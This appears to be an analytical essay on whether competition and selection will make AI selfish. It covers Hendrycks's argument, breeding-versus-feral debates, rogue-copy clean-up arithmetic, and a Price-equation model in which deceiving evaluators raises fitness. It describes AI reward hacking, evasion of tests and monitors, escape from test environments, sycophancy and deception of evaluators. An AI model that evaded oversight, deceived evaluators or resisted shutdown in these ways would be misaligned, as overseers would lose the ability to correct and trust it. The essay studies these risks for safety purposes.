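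However, the groups that compete today are mostly firms and countries, which depend on people. A country whose AI ruined its population would lose its engineers, taxpayers and soldiers, and would probably fall behind its rivals. This dependence protects people for now, but the protection will weaken if AI takes over those roles, as Kulveit and colleagues warned.

More intelligent AI systems might reason their way to morality. Hendrycks says this would keep people safe only if three conditions hold: moral claims can be true and reason can discover them, the true ones are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding, there would be a 34% chance that all three did. The second condition may not hold. An AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might conclude that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with digital minds.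 One that followed Kant might never lie to people or kill them, but it wouldn't necessarily care whether their lives went well.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects intelligence alone to make AI moral. It is a weaker reply to developers who train a model to treat people well, because they don't need the model to discover moral truths by itself. They still need it to act on what it has learned, including when nobody is watching.

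Hendrycks also assumes, in discussing reciprocity and kin and group selection, that altruism lasts only while it is adaptive. But selection shapes psychological mechanisms, which can keep producing a behaviour after it stops being adaptive, or produce it in situations where it never was. People rescue stranded whales and campaign against factory farming, although neither whales nor hens will ever return the help. An AI that learned to treat people well while it needed them might keep doing so afterwards. A habit of cooperating with other AI systems might also extend to humans.

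This objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out Hendrycks's conclusion, because a disposition that puts a system at a disadvantage still loses ground to variants that lack it, though perhaps slowly. In the earlier example of the AI assistants, a variant with a 2% advantage needed 233 generations to grow from 1% of the population to a majority. That would take almost 6,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than four hours if an AI generation lasted a minute. However, software can be copied almost perfectly, so the less altruistic variant might never appear unless someone makes it, though Hendrycks expects that someone will.

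### The proposed counterforces

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is inevitable. His proposals cover the goals that developers give AI, safeguards inside each system, and institutions that govern many systems at once.

Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but a reward often encourages something its designer didn't intend. In a boat-racing game, an AI that researchers had trained to score points kept circling to hit the same three targets. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored more than it would have by finishing the race. Hendrycks also describes a dog in Paris that received a steak for saving a child from the Seine and began pushing children in. Cowen was unimpressed by this kind of evidence, and thought another of the stories, about people in colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them, was probably false. The boat race is better evidence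 because it involved an AI.

Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, sometimes very severely, without removing them from the population. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation that predatory people usually restrain themselves when they expect punishment, so they survive and pass on their inclinations. An AI that can tell when it is being tested might escape selection in the same way.

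Hendrycks therefore also wants safeguards inside the system. Developers could check whether an AI's statements match its internal beliefs, inspect its workings with other AI tools, or add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks immoral actions. He has reservations about all of these. An honesty check fails if the AI sincerely believes something false and convenient, as people often do. In one survey, 94% of academics said they were in the top half of their field. Neural networks may also remain too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

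Hendrycks's proposal for institutions again draws on Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys the strongest male dominates, but humans can band together against a would-be tyrant. Hendrycks proposes that AI systems, with human help, form a similar coalition to stop any one AI from seizing power. He calls this coalition an AI "Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's term for a sovereign that keeps the peace.

This might work if power is spread widely enough, but Hendrycks admits that a coalition is useless against an AI stronger than all its members combined. The members could also collude against the humans they are supposed to protect. To prevent this, he wants them to remain dependent on people, perhaps because developers have built them to function properly only when humans are doing well. But he has already argued that AI systems will do better without humans, and he accepts that they may eventually evolve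 around such a restriction. Mohseni's result about monitors, described earlier, adds another difficulty. If the coalition's members come from the same population as the offenders, they become less reliable when offenders become common.

Hendrycks compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a stack of them may block everything. If three safeguards each caught 90% of dangerous systems independently, only one in a thousand would get past them all, but his own theory suggests that this is too optimistic. The next generation will be made up of successors to the systems that get through, so the population will come to consist of systems that can evade the safeguards. A safeguard against selection therefore has to keep changing or reduce the advantage that dangerous traits bring.

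Governments can reduce that advantage through regulation. Hendrycks cites American aviation as a model, where regulators must approve new aircraft and deaths have fallen by 95% in twenty years. But aviation rules grew out of a long series of crashes, and regulators might not be able to learn from AI failures in the same way. He also advises against giving AI systems legal rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which systems survive.

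### Can rivals agree to slow down?

Lastly, Hendrycks recommends that companies and countries cooperate to remove the competitive pressure itself. By late 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies were publicly proposing steps toward such cooperation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had hoped for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Such a race would directly answer Hendrycks's first premise, since competition would favour safer systems. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that developers had to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

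OpenAI followed in November with a proposal for measuring the pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Each company would commit not to pass a common limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed level.

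In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies aren't left behind. They said that in September OpenAI paused both training and tests of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", in response to an AI agent breaking out of a test environment.

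Here a competitor is describing the pressure in Hendrycks's first premise, although OpenAI also has an obvious interest in its rivals slowing down. The pause also shows that a company can resist the pressure, at least for a while. A shared limit would make restraint easier, since no company would lose its place by stopping. However, Constantin noted that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

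Kaplan (2026) gave Anthropic's answer on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but identified three drawbacks of using this measure as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), describes these drawbacks most fully.

Perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining results, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

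Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat at almost no cost by training a model so that its perplexity looks worse without reducing its capabilities. The remaining drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

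Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results that a grader can see, which is the kind of selection Hendrycks worries about most. If a limit on pretraining alone led developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, it could slow AI progress overall while increasing the pressure on models to get results by any means the grader doesn't notice.

A cap might not slow AI progress much, either. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies'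 models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are harder to measure but closer to what people fear. A model's ability to evade monitoring, for example, affects whether anyone can select against hidden bad behaviour.

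Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. This addresses the last step in Hendrycks's story, where AI takes over the design of its successors. If a new model appeared every six months, the wait would take up less than 8% of the time between models. Amodei calls it a first small step. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing down a little when the driver needs to stop. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment.

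So far the rival companies have found it easier to exchange information than to agree on restraint. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's figures would help competitors, and Kaplan responded within two weeks by publishing Anthropic's. Hendrycks expects this kind of reciprocity to fail between humans and AI, but it can work between the companies because they still have something to offer each other. A binding limit, however, would require the companies to give up far more than they did by publishing a graph. It would also leave some of the selection pressure in place, because customers would still choose between the systems below the limit, and an AI told not to get caught breaking the law could still outsell one told to obey it.

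Any agreement would also need to include enough of the competitors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require a slowdown of many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

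## Is AI development closer to breeding or to evolution in the wild?

The proposals to slow AI down assume that competition, left alone, will favour dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich doubt this. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that spaniel breeding does too, and spaniels haven't become selfish or domineering. The conditions don't specify where variation comes from or who decides which variants reproduce.

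Hendrycks mentions the difference between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, but ignores it because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that both count as selection. They object that Hendrycks uses this broad definition of selection to show that AI evolves, and then uses what happens in the wild to predict that AI will be selfish.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

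Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher who corrected Lewontin's account of fitness, also compared evolving populations by placing them in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. Marginal cases include empires, which grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. Four of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss matter most for AI.

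Evolution depends partly on how accurately individuals are copied. If copying is too inaccurate, useful traits disappear before they spread, and if it is perfect, nothing new appears. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one error per ten billion letters of DNA. Computers can copy a model's parameters exactly, so nearly all the variation in AI comes from changes that people make on purpose.

AI systems can also change in larger steps than organisms do. Most genetic changes are small, although a single mutation can occasionally produce an extra limb. Fine-tuning changes a model modestly, but a developer can instead train a new design from scratch.

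Inheritance is vertical if traits pass only from parents to offspring, and horizontal if they also pass between individuals in different lineages. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, points out in *The Resource Frame* that AI teams can adopt each other's useful designs immediately, whereas bats will never acquire the wings that birds evolved. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection acts more weakly on lineages that share traits horizontally. But horizontal inheritance can spread bad traits as well as good ones. Antibiotic resistance spreads partly through genes that bacteria pass to each other, and Microsoft's Sydney persona reached other companies' models through text on the internet.

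The last dimension, and the most important for Boudry and Friederich, is whether selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight. They think who does the selecting matters more than where the variation comes from. A breeder who chooses the gentlest puppies can produce a gentle breed of dog even if the mutations are random.

AI development is very different from evolution in the wild on all four measures. But the first three mainly affect how fast a population changes and how easy its ancestry is to trace. Only the fourth helps us much to predict whether the result will be good for people, and for that we also need to know what the selectors want.

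### The domestication argument

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats meet this standard only partly, since most of them choose their own mates. AI has so far clearly met it. For example, people at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5; it didn't emerge from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Even when developers use evolutionary methods within a project, they decide when to start, change or stop the process.

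Selection by people can produce the opposite of selfishness. Owners kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from breeding, and many breeds are now gentle and obedient. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out deceitful or power-hungry AI in the same way. But they don't think domestication guarantees safety. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI to be lethal while keeping full control of its reproduction.

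On this argument, AI's traits will depend on what its breeders want and how well they can get it, so AI could still be harmful. A market has many breeders, and none of them chooses the overall outcome. Boudry and Friederich use two other dangerous technologies to argue that this needn't end badly.

Hendrycks uses aviation to show that regulation can work. Boudry and Friederich add that airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit generated, even counting its accidents, although critics once predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

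These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, but they are a poor guide to AI. Air passengers have good reason to choose the safer airline because they bear the risk of a crash, whereas someone who buys an AI system may bear almost none of the harm it does to other people. Nuclear safety may also have been expensive. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think excessive regulation has significantly held the industry back, and an AI company held back in this way would fall behind rivals with looser rules.

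Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two differences between AI and a reactor, but they don't think either would make AI selfish. AI has far more uses, so it can fail in more ways, and its makers don't fully understand how it works. Plant breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, and some potato varieties turned poisonous, but people still chose which potatoes to plant.

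Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while humans control how AI systems reproduce. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for money and computing power, the result could be AI that seeks dominance and resists being switched off. They call this "going feral". They add that even then selection might not be blind, since intelligent systems could plan their own successors. That may be true, but it is little comfort, because the systems would be planning by their own criteria rather than human ones.

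### Evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI may be close to going feral. Their paper *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, deals with systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody chooses the survivors. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates this distinction with the one between domesticated and feral AI.

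Some evidence about ecosystems comes from computer programs that researchers have allowed to evolve. The biologist Tom Ray wrote the best-known example, Tierra, in 1990. According to *The artificial life lesson*, he got the idea as a graduate student at Harvard, when a stranger from MIT's AI laboratory mentioned that a program could copy itself. Ray saw at once that such programs would evolve if they also mutated.

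Tierra started with a single program that could only copy itself. The copies competed for memory and processing time, and Ray set them no other goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that parasites evolved, followed by resistance in their hosts and then hyperparasites that exploited the parasites. The parasites skipped the resource-intensive work of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. Some programs also began to cooperate, and cheats invaded them.

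The parasitic programs in Tierra weren't intelligent, so exploitation doesn't require intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes the same point with rabies, a simple virus that manipulates the mammals it infects. But Tierra is evidence only about ecosystems. Its programs could succeed at nothing but copying themselves, and no one removed the parasites, so Tierra doesn't show what happens when a company sells programs that customers can return.

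AI might also evolve much faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian model, and deliberately improve its design instead of relying on chance mutations. The HUN-REN Centre adds that AI and humans need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually take some that people need to survive. On this view, AI could become dangerous well before it matched human intelligence.

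Müller and colleagues think some current methods are already "edging closer" to an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents rewrite their own code. Boudry replies that these agents reproduce according to their scores on two sets of programming problems that people chose. He seems right about this case, which is a form of breeding with an unusually inventive source of variation.

Müller and colleagues also object that the domestication argument assumes central control. An AI company may select for docility, but a platform that adapts its model may select for engagement or for getting past filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Boudry answers that domestication has rarely had a central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops for their own purposes, and he thinks this variety of aims makes it less likely that all AI will become selfish. If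 someone breeds addictive AI, he argues, the harm comes from human intent, as it does with cigarettes.

Whether AI development is closer to breeding or to evolution in the wild matters for the remedy, because a court can penalize a developer but not a natural process. The harm to people is the same either way. Having many developers is reassuring only if they want different things. If most of them want an AI that beats the competition, their separate choices could all push AI development in the same direction.

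### Control and escape

*Evolvable AI* gives another reason to distrust the comparison with farm animals. Developers select AI for intelligence, which helps with escaping, whereas breeders selected animals for traits that don't, such as the taste of their milk or the colour of their fur. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, while developers now want AI that can write software and find security flaws. Boudry's reply is about whether an AI would try to escape, and a system with those skills would be better at escaping if it did try.

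As with Hendrycks's safeguards, any imperfect control over reproduction will select for the ability to evade it. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million rogue copies of an AI system are spreading online, and 100 of them are a variant that hides better. Each clean-up removes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of the variant copies. Because so few ordinary copies survive, the variant's share rises quickly, from 0.01% to 4.8% after one clean-up and, if both kinds regrow at the same rate, to 96% after the second.

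This helps explain why the researchers want centralised human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They would also regulate model variants as genetic material and change the selection pressures so that they don't favour deception. Complete control now seems unachievable, because people around the world have already downloaded open-weight models and no authority can recall the copies. Imperfect control can still be worth having, just as antibiotics have saved many lives despite breeding resistance. The argument is strongest as a reason to act before a rogue population exists, because until then selection has nothing to act on.

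Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world. He argues that obedient AI would hunt feral AI, much as antivirus companies have kept computer viruses in check for decades, and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But his paper with Friederich lists most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they don't mutate. Human programmers make most of the improvements, so the history of antivirus software is weak evidence of how defenders would cope with a population that evolved by itself.

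A more encouraging comment on Boudry's essay argues that feral dogs differ from wolves because humans bred their ancestors. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they are still more likely to lick people than bite them. Escaped AI would likewise start with the habits its developers had trained into it. How long those habits lasted would depend on how many generations passed, and software can go through generations quickly.

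### Does AI already deceive people?

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter that PNAS published in July 2026, and Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal. They appealed to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution also harms people. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more pollution from fossil fuels and tens of thousands of early deaths. Yet he supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. In practice, they therefore disagree mostly about how tightly to control the AI that people are still breeding.

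They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI leverage over humans, whether the deception evolved or emerged from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain other abilities, including copying itself with heritable changes, which would make an ecosystem possible.

Boudry thinks training produces only the appearance of deception. In biology, a deceiver gains something at its victim's expense. A moth with misleading wing patterns doesn't intend to deceive, but its genes spread if the patterns fool predators. He thinks a language model that lies is just continuing a story, as it is when it declares undying love in a romantic scene. A deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether anyone believes it.

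This fits badly with Boudry's other argument that AI companies retrain deceptive models and so select against deception. If they do, a model's future depends on whether they catch it deceiving. Müller and colleagues' point about leverage doesn't require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, though Boudry is right that a properly Darwinian account would. A forged invoice costs the victim the same amount whether or not the system that wrote it had anything to gain.

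Boudry's distinction matters for predicting what a system will do next. A model that merely imitates deceivers should lie whenever the situation resembles one in which people lie, even if the lie doesn't benefit the model, while one with interests of its own should lie more selectively.

### Is it enough to select on outward behaviour?

Müller and colleagues argue that breeding could go wrong even while humans stay in charge. As AI becomes more complex, breeders will be able to judge it only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. However, a hidden flaw in an AI model could endanger many more people than one in a dog, because the model may be running in millions of copies that all fail in the same circumstances.

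Breeders can also change a trait without meaning to. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created small markets in which twenty AI agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents never learned the rules or their results, so they had no chance to scheme.

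In one market, agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. They paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The average agent used 309 tokens in the first round. At that rate, it would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, average use had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy, which the rules neither rewarded nor penalized, had also fallen, from 37% to 10%.

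The two traits are linked because the model does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Prompts that told it to stay silent saved money but made its answers much worse. One surviving prompt included the words "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from the same founder.

In a second market, the researchers fined agents for wrong answers and let them write as much as they liked, and accuracy rose to 94%. In another version, which removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, though that change could have been chance. Since accuracy didn't fall in that version, the rewording alone doesn't explain the collapse in the first market.

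A real customer would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. But customers can't easily check much of the work they give to AI. For example, they may not notice that a summary of a long contract omits an important clause. The experiment partly supports Boudry, because the breeders got accurate agents as soon as they rewarded accuracy. It also supports Müller and colleagues, because rewarding one trait damaged another, and in other cases nobody may be measuring the damaged trait.

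### Does AI have interests at all?

Boudry thinks many fears about AI confuse two meanings of "goal". An animal's goals are lasting drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive, whereas a program's are narrow targets that somebody gave it. He says a language model will stay idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that are trying to survive. Because this selection rewards performance on tasks, Drexler expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Some AI products are also loose collections of models that start up for a brief job and then stop, so there may be no lasting entity to have a drive.

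Selection acts on parts in animals too. It changes which genes are common, and it has still produced whole animals that want to live, so the fact that it acts on parts can't settle the matter. The important difference is the criterion for selection: genes spread by being copied, which usually requires keeping an animal alive long enough to breed, whereas training keeps whatever parameters score well. Drexler's argument holds as long as protecting itself doesn't help a system score well. Some researchers also expect capable agents to protect themselves as a means to almost any goal, but Boudry considers this argument weak.

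AI agents are also becoming more persistent. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory as it runs, without anyone resetting its environment. These changes last, but they don't give the agent an interest in surviving.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the difference between organisms and AI to the first living cells. An organism must keep rebuilding itself or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal substitutes for selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. AI produces answers for people instead of producing itself. If its power failed, Heylighen argues, it would stop and do nothing to restore it. He concludes that AI has preferences it acquired from humans but no drive to dominate them.

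This explains well why AI needn't be afraid of death, but it is a less convincing reason not to worry about what AI will do. An AI with no interests of its own can still act against people's interests. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were apparently concerned with how they were graded rather than with survival.

### Is an AI that pleases people harmless?

Heylighen argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). He considers this the opposite of selfishness, but not harmless. He says chatbots have already encouraged the delusions of vulnerable people, some of whom developed psychosis or killed themselves.

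A system can spread because of a trait that harms the people who choose it, even if it isn't aiming at anything bad. Like the recommendation algorithms in Hendrycks's example, it spreads because people keep coming back to it. This is a conflict of interest in the sense used here, and it arises even when humans, like breeders, fully control which systems spread.

The harm can also reach people who never used the system. If two neighbours each ask a flattering assistant about their boundary dispute, it may tell both that they are right, and both may then call a lawyer. Political leaders could have the same problem with higher stakes. Davidson thought that truthful AI advisers would warn powerful people before they lost control, but advisers selected to please might assure them that everything was fine.

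Sycophancy also makes domestication less reliable, because people who are told what they want to hear may not notice when something has gone wrong. Boudry cites sycophancy as a sign of how strongly companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AI towards obedience. It is good evidence that AI responds to human selection, but it does little to show that humans are selecting for what is good for them. Sycophancy is still easier to correct than a feral population, since the developer can retrain or withdraw the model.

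### Signs that a breeder scenario is ending

Rana and Singh think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be of little use to regulators unless they can measure it. They would examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and memory, and ask whether it could become a lineage. They propose checking for five properties:

- Replication: the system can start new copies or instances by itself.
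- Heredity: changes to the system persist and pass to later versions.
- Variation: the system can rewrite itself, or people or other programs can fine-tune it or merge it with another.
- Selection: something in the environment affects which versions continue.
- Access: the system can use things like browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Several of these are already ordinary features of AI agents, and most are compatible with breeding. Replication matters most because someone who controls which copies run can still stop a bad variant. Rana and Singh would therefore forbid AI systems from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. They would also require shutdown tests, variants that developers can revoke, and records of each system's ancestry.

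Human control could fade even while these rules remained in force. Suppose an AI proposes changes to its successor, and its developers approve 999 out of every 1,000 without reading them. The developers are still formally the breeders, but the AI is making nearly all the choices. To detect this, regulators could check how often people reject proposals and whether they catch faulty ones that an auditor has planted.

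Outside the laboratory, an early warning would be a running copy of an AI system that nobody had started and nobody was paying for. It would be more serious if such copies passed on changes that no developer had made. The clearest evidence that the ecosystem scenario had begun would be if each clean-up left copies that were harder to find than the last, even though no human programmer was improving them.

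## When does selection for success also reward deception?

Cowen asked for a formal model of how selection would act on AI. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) provides one for the case where AI systems design their own successors and humans decide which of them get computing power. One of its results concerns when selection will favour AI systems that deceive their human evaluators.

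### The Price equation

The mathematics starts from an equation by George Price, who worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project long before he turned to evolutionary theory. It splits any change in a population's average trait into two parts. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it essentially like this:

ΔE(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait a parent has. E is the average over the population, so ΔE(*z*) is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. The relative fitness *w* is a parent's fitness divided by the population average, and Δ*z* is the change in the trait from a parent to its offspring. The covariance Cov(*w*, *z*) is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The first term on the right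 is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of transmission, meaning any systematic difference between parents and offspring.

Suppose half of a population of AI systems never deceives its evaluators and has a fitness of 1.0. The other half has a deception score of 0.2 and a fitness of 1.2, because it makes a better impression. Average deception is 0.100 and average fitness is 1.1, so the relative fitnesses are 0.909 for the honest half and 1.091 for the deceptive half. The average of *w* × *z* is

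½ × 0.909 × 0 + ½ × 1.091 × 0.2 = 0.109

and subtracting 1 × 0.100 leaves a covariance of 0.009. If successors are exactly like their parents, the transmission term is zero, and average deception rises from 0.100 to about 0.109.

Now suppose developers retrain the deceivers' successors and cut their deception by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18. The transmission term becomes ½ × 1.091 × (−0.02), or −0.011. This outweighs the effect of selection, and average deception falls to 0.098. If the retraining cut deception by only a twentieth, the average would still rise, to 0.104.

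Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing by itself. Some critics compare it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful to a child learning the game. To predict what happens to deception over many generations, we also need to know how much deception adds to fitness and what kind of successors each system produces.

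If the trait is fitness itself and offspring are identical to their parents, the equation implies that average fitness can never fall. With mutation, it can fall, even in biology. A very fit type can lose out to a less fit one if mutations greatly reduce the fitness of most of its offspring but do less harm to the other type's. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. AI systems that redesign themselves could change much more in a generation than a virus does, so the transmission term could easily be larger than the selection term.

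### A tree of programs

Harris therefore replaces small random mutations with an infinite tree of programs, in which each program branches to the successors it might design. Lineages never return to an earlier program. There are many possible programs, since the number that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, although nearly all of them would crash or do nothing.

Two quantities determine what happens. *Q*(*n* | *m*) is the probability that program *m*, if it produces a successor at all, produces program *n*. Humans can't control this, because a program does whatever it does when they run it. The fitness *f*(*m*) is the amount of computing power that humans give to *m*'s successors, and they control it completely. If *y*(*m*, *t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the amount of program *n* in the next generation is

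*y*(*n*, *t* + 1) = Σ *Q*(*n* | *m*) × *f*(*m*) × *y*(*m*, *t*)

where the sum runs over all possible parents *m*. In the terms used earlier, this is a breeder scenario in which the breeders have handed over the design work. It resembles the case of developers who approve an AI's proposals for its successor, except that here they can give each proposal as much or as little computing power as they like.

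A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will do. For example, one program might have a fitness of 2.0 but successors that all have a fitness of 1.1, while a second program and all its successors have a fitness of 1.2. The first lineage is larger for six generations. The second overtakes it in the seventh, and from then on the first lineage's share shrinks towards zero.

The lineage exponent measures this long-run success. It is the average factor by which a lineage grows per generation, taken over an endless number of generations. If *Z*(*n*, *s*) is the size of the lineage *s* generations after it started with one unit of program *n*, the exponent is

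*g*(*n*) = lim *Z*(*n*, *s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

provided that this settles on a value. The exponents in the example are 1.1 and 1.2. The average is geometric, so bad generations count heavily. A lineage that alternately triples and halves has an exponent of only about 1.22. Descendants can't have a higher exponent than their ancestor, since everything they produce is also part of the ancestor's lineage.

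In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that edit their own code, and found a mismatch between an agent's score on programming tests and its potential for further self-improvement. They proposed judging an agent by the scores of its descendants instead. Safety testing probably has a similar limitation, since a developer who has established that a system is honest still doesn't know what kind of successors it will design.

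### When does fitness rise?

In Harris's model, fitness can fall to zero if every program designs only one successor and each successor is worse than the program that designed it. Humans control the computing power but have nothing better to use it for.

Fitness does rise under a condition called η-locking, after the Greek letter eta. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, where η is greater than zero and the same for all programs. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever produces more locked copies. In symbols, each program *n* has a chain of copies *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, such that

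*Q*(*r*₁ | *n*) ≥ η, *Q*(*r*ₖ₊₁ | *r*ₖ) = 1 and *f*(*r*ₖ) = *f*(*n*) for every *k*

Suppose fitness also has an upper limit, and let *f*\* be the highest fitness that the founder's descendants can reach or come arbitrarily close to. Harris proves that average fitness then converges on *f*\*, and that the share of programs with noticeably lower fitness shrinks toward zero. This happens because locking preserves good programs. Once a good program has appeared, its locked copies keep multiplying at the full rate, whatever mistakes its other successors make, and they outgrow less fit lineages.

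The maximum is only the best that this founder's descendants can reach, which may be far below the best possible program. Locked copies also eventually make up almost the entire population, so nearly every AI system copies itself and hardly any design anything new.

Part of the condition is realistic, since a company can easily keep an exact copy of every model it makes. The assumption that the copy's fitness never changes is much less realistic. A chatbot that beat all its rivals in 2023 would attract few customers today, even with identical parameters.

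A weaker condition requires only that each program have a probability of η or more of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees long-run growth of at least η × *f*\*. If η is 0.1, this lower bound is a tenth of the maximum, and average fitness can fluctuate forever.

### What happens when deception pays

Harris then divides fitness into two parts:

*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D

The first part comes from real capability and the second from deceiving evaluators. An AI can have any combination of the two, and they evolve independently, so a deceptive AI is just as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and limited fitness, both parts converge on their highest reachable values.

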